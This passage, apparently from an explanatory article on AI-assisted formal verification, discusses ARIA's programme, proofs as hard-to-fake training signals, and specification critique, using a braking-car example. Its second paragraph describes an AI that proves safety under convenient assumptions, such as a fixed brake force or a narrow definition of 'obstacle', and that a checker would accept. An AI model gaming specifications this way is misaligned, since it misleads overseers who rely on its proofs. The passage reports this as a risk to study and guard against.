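Making proofs easier to produce would remove several of the obstacles described in earlier sections. For example, AI could search for the control envelopes that VerSAILLE needs, prove them safe and repeat the proofs whenever engineers change a design. ARIA also expects proof checkers to be useful for training AI, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it much harder to fake than a passed test. But AI does not remove the worst-case difficulty of verifying neural networks, and a network with billions of parameters may have no short proof of safety.

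A checker also cannot verify that the theorem is the right one to prove. An AI that has to prove the braking car safe could assume that the brakes deliver 7 m/s², or define "obstacle" as something that touches the road, which excludes a low-hanging branch. The checker would accept either proof if every step followed. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and part of ARIA's programme develops ways for people to inspect them.

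Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to criticize specifications and to find situations in which two candidate specifications disagree. For the braking car, one candidate might forbid only hitting the lorry, while another also forbids stopping so abruptly that a following car cannot avoid a collision. An AI could produce a scenario, with speeds and distances, in which the two disagree. People would still have to decide which risk the car should take, and engineers would have to measure how hard it can brake on a wet road.
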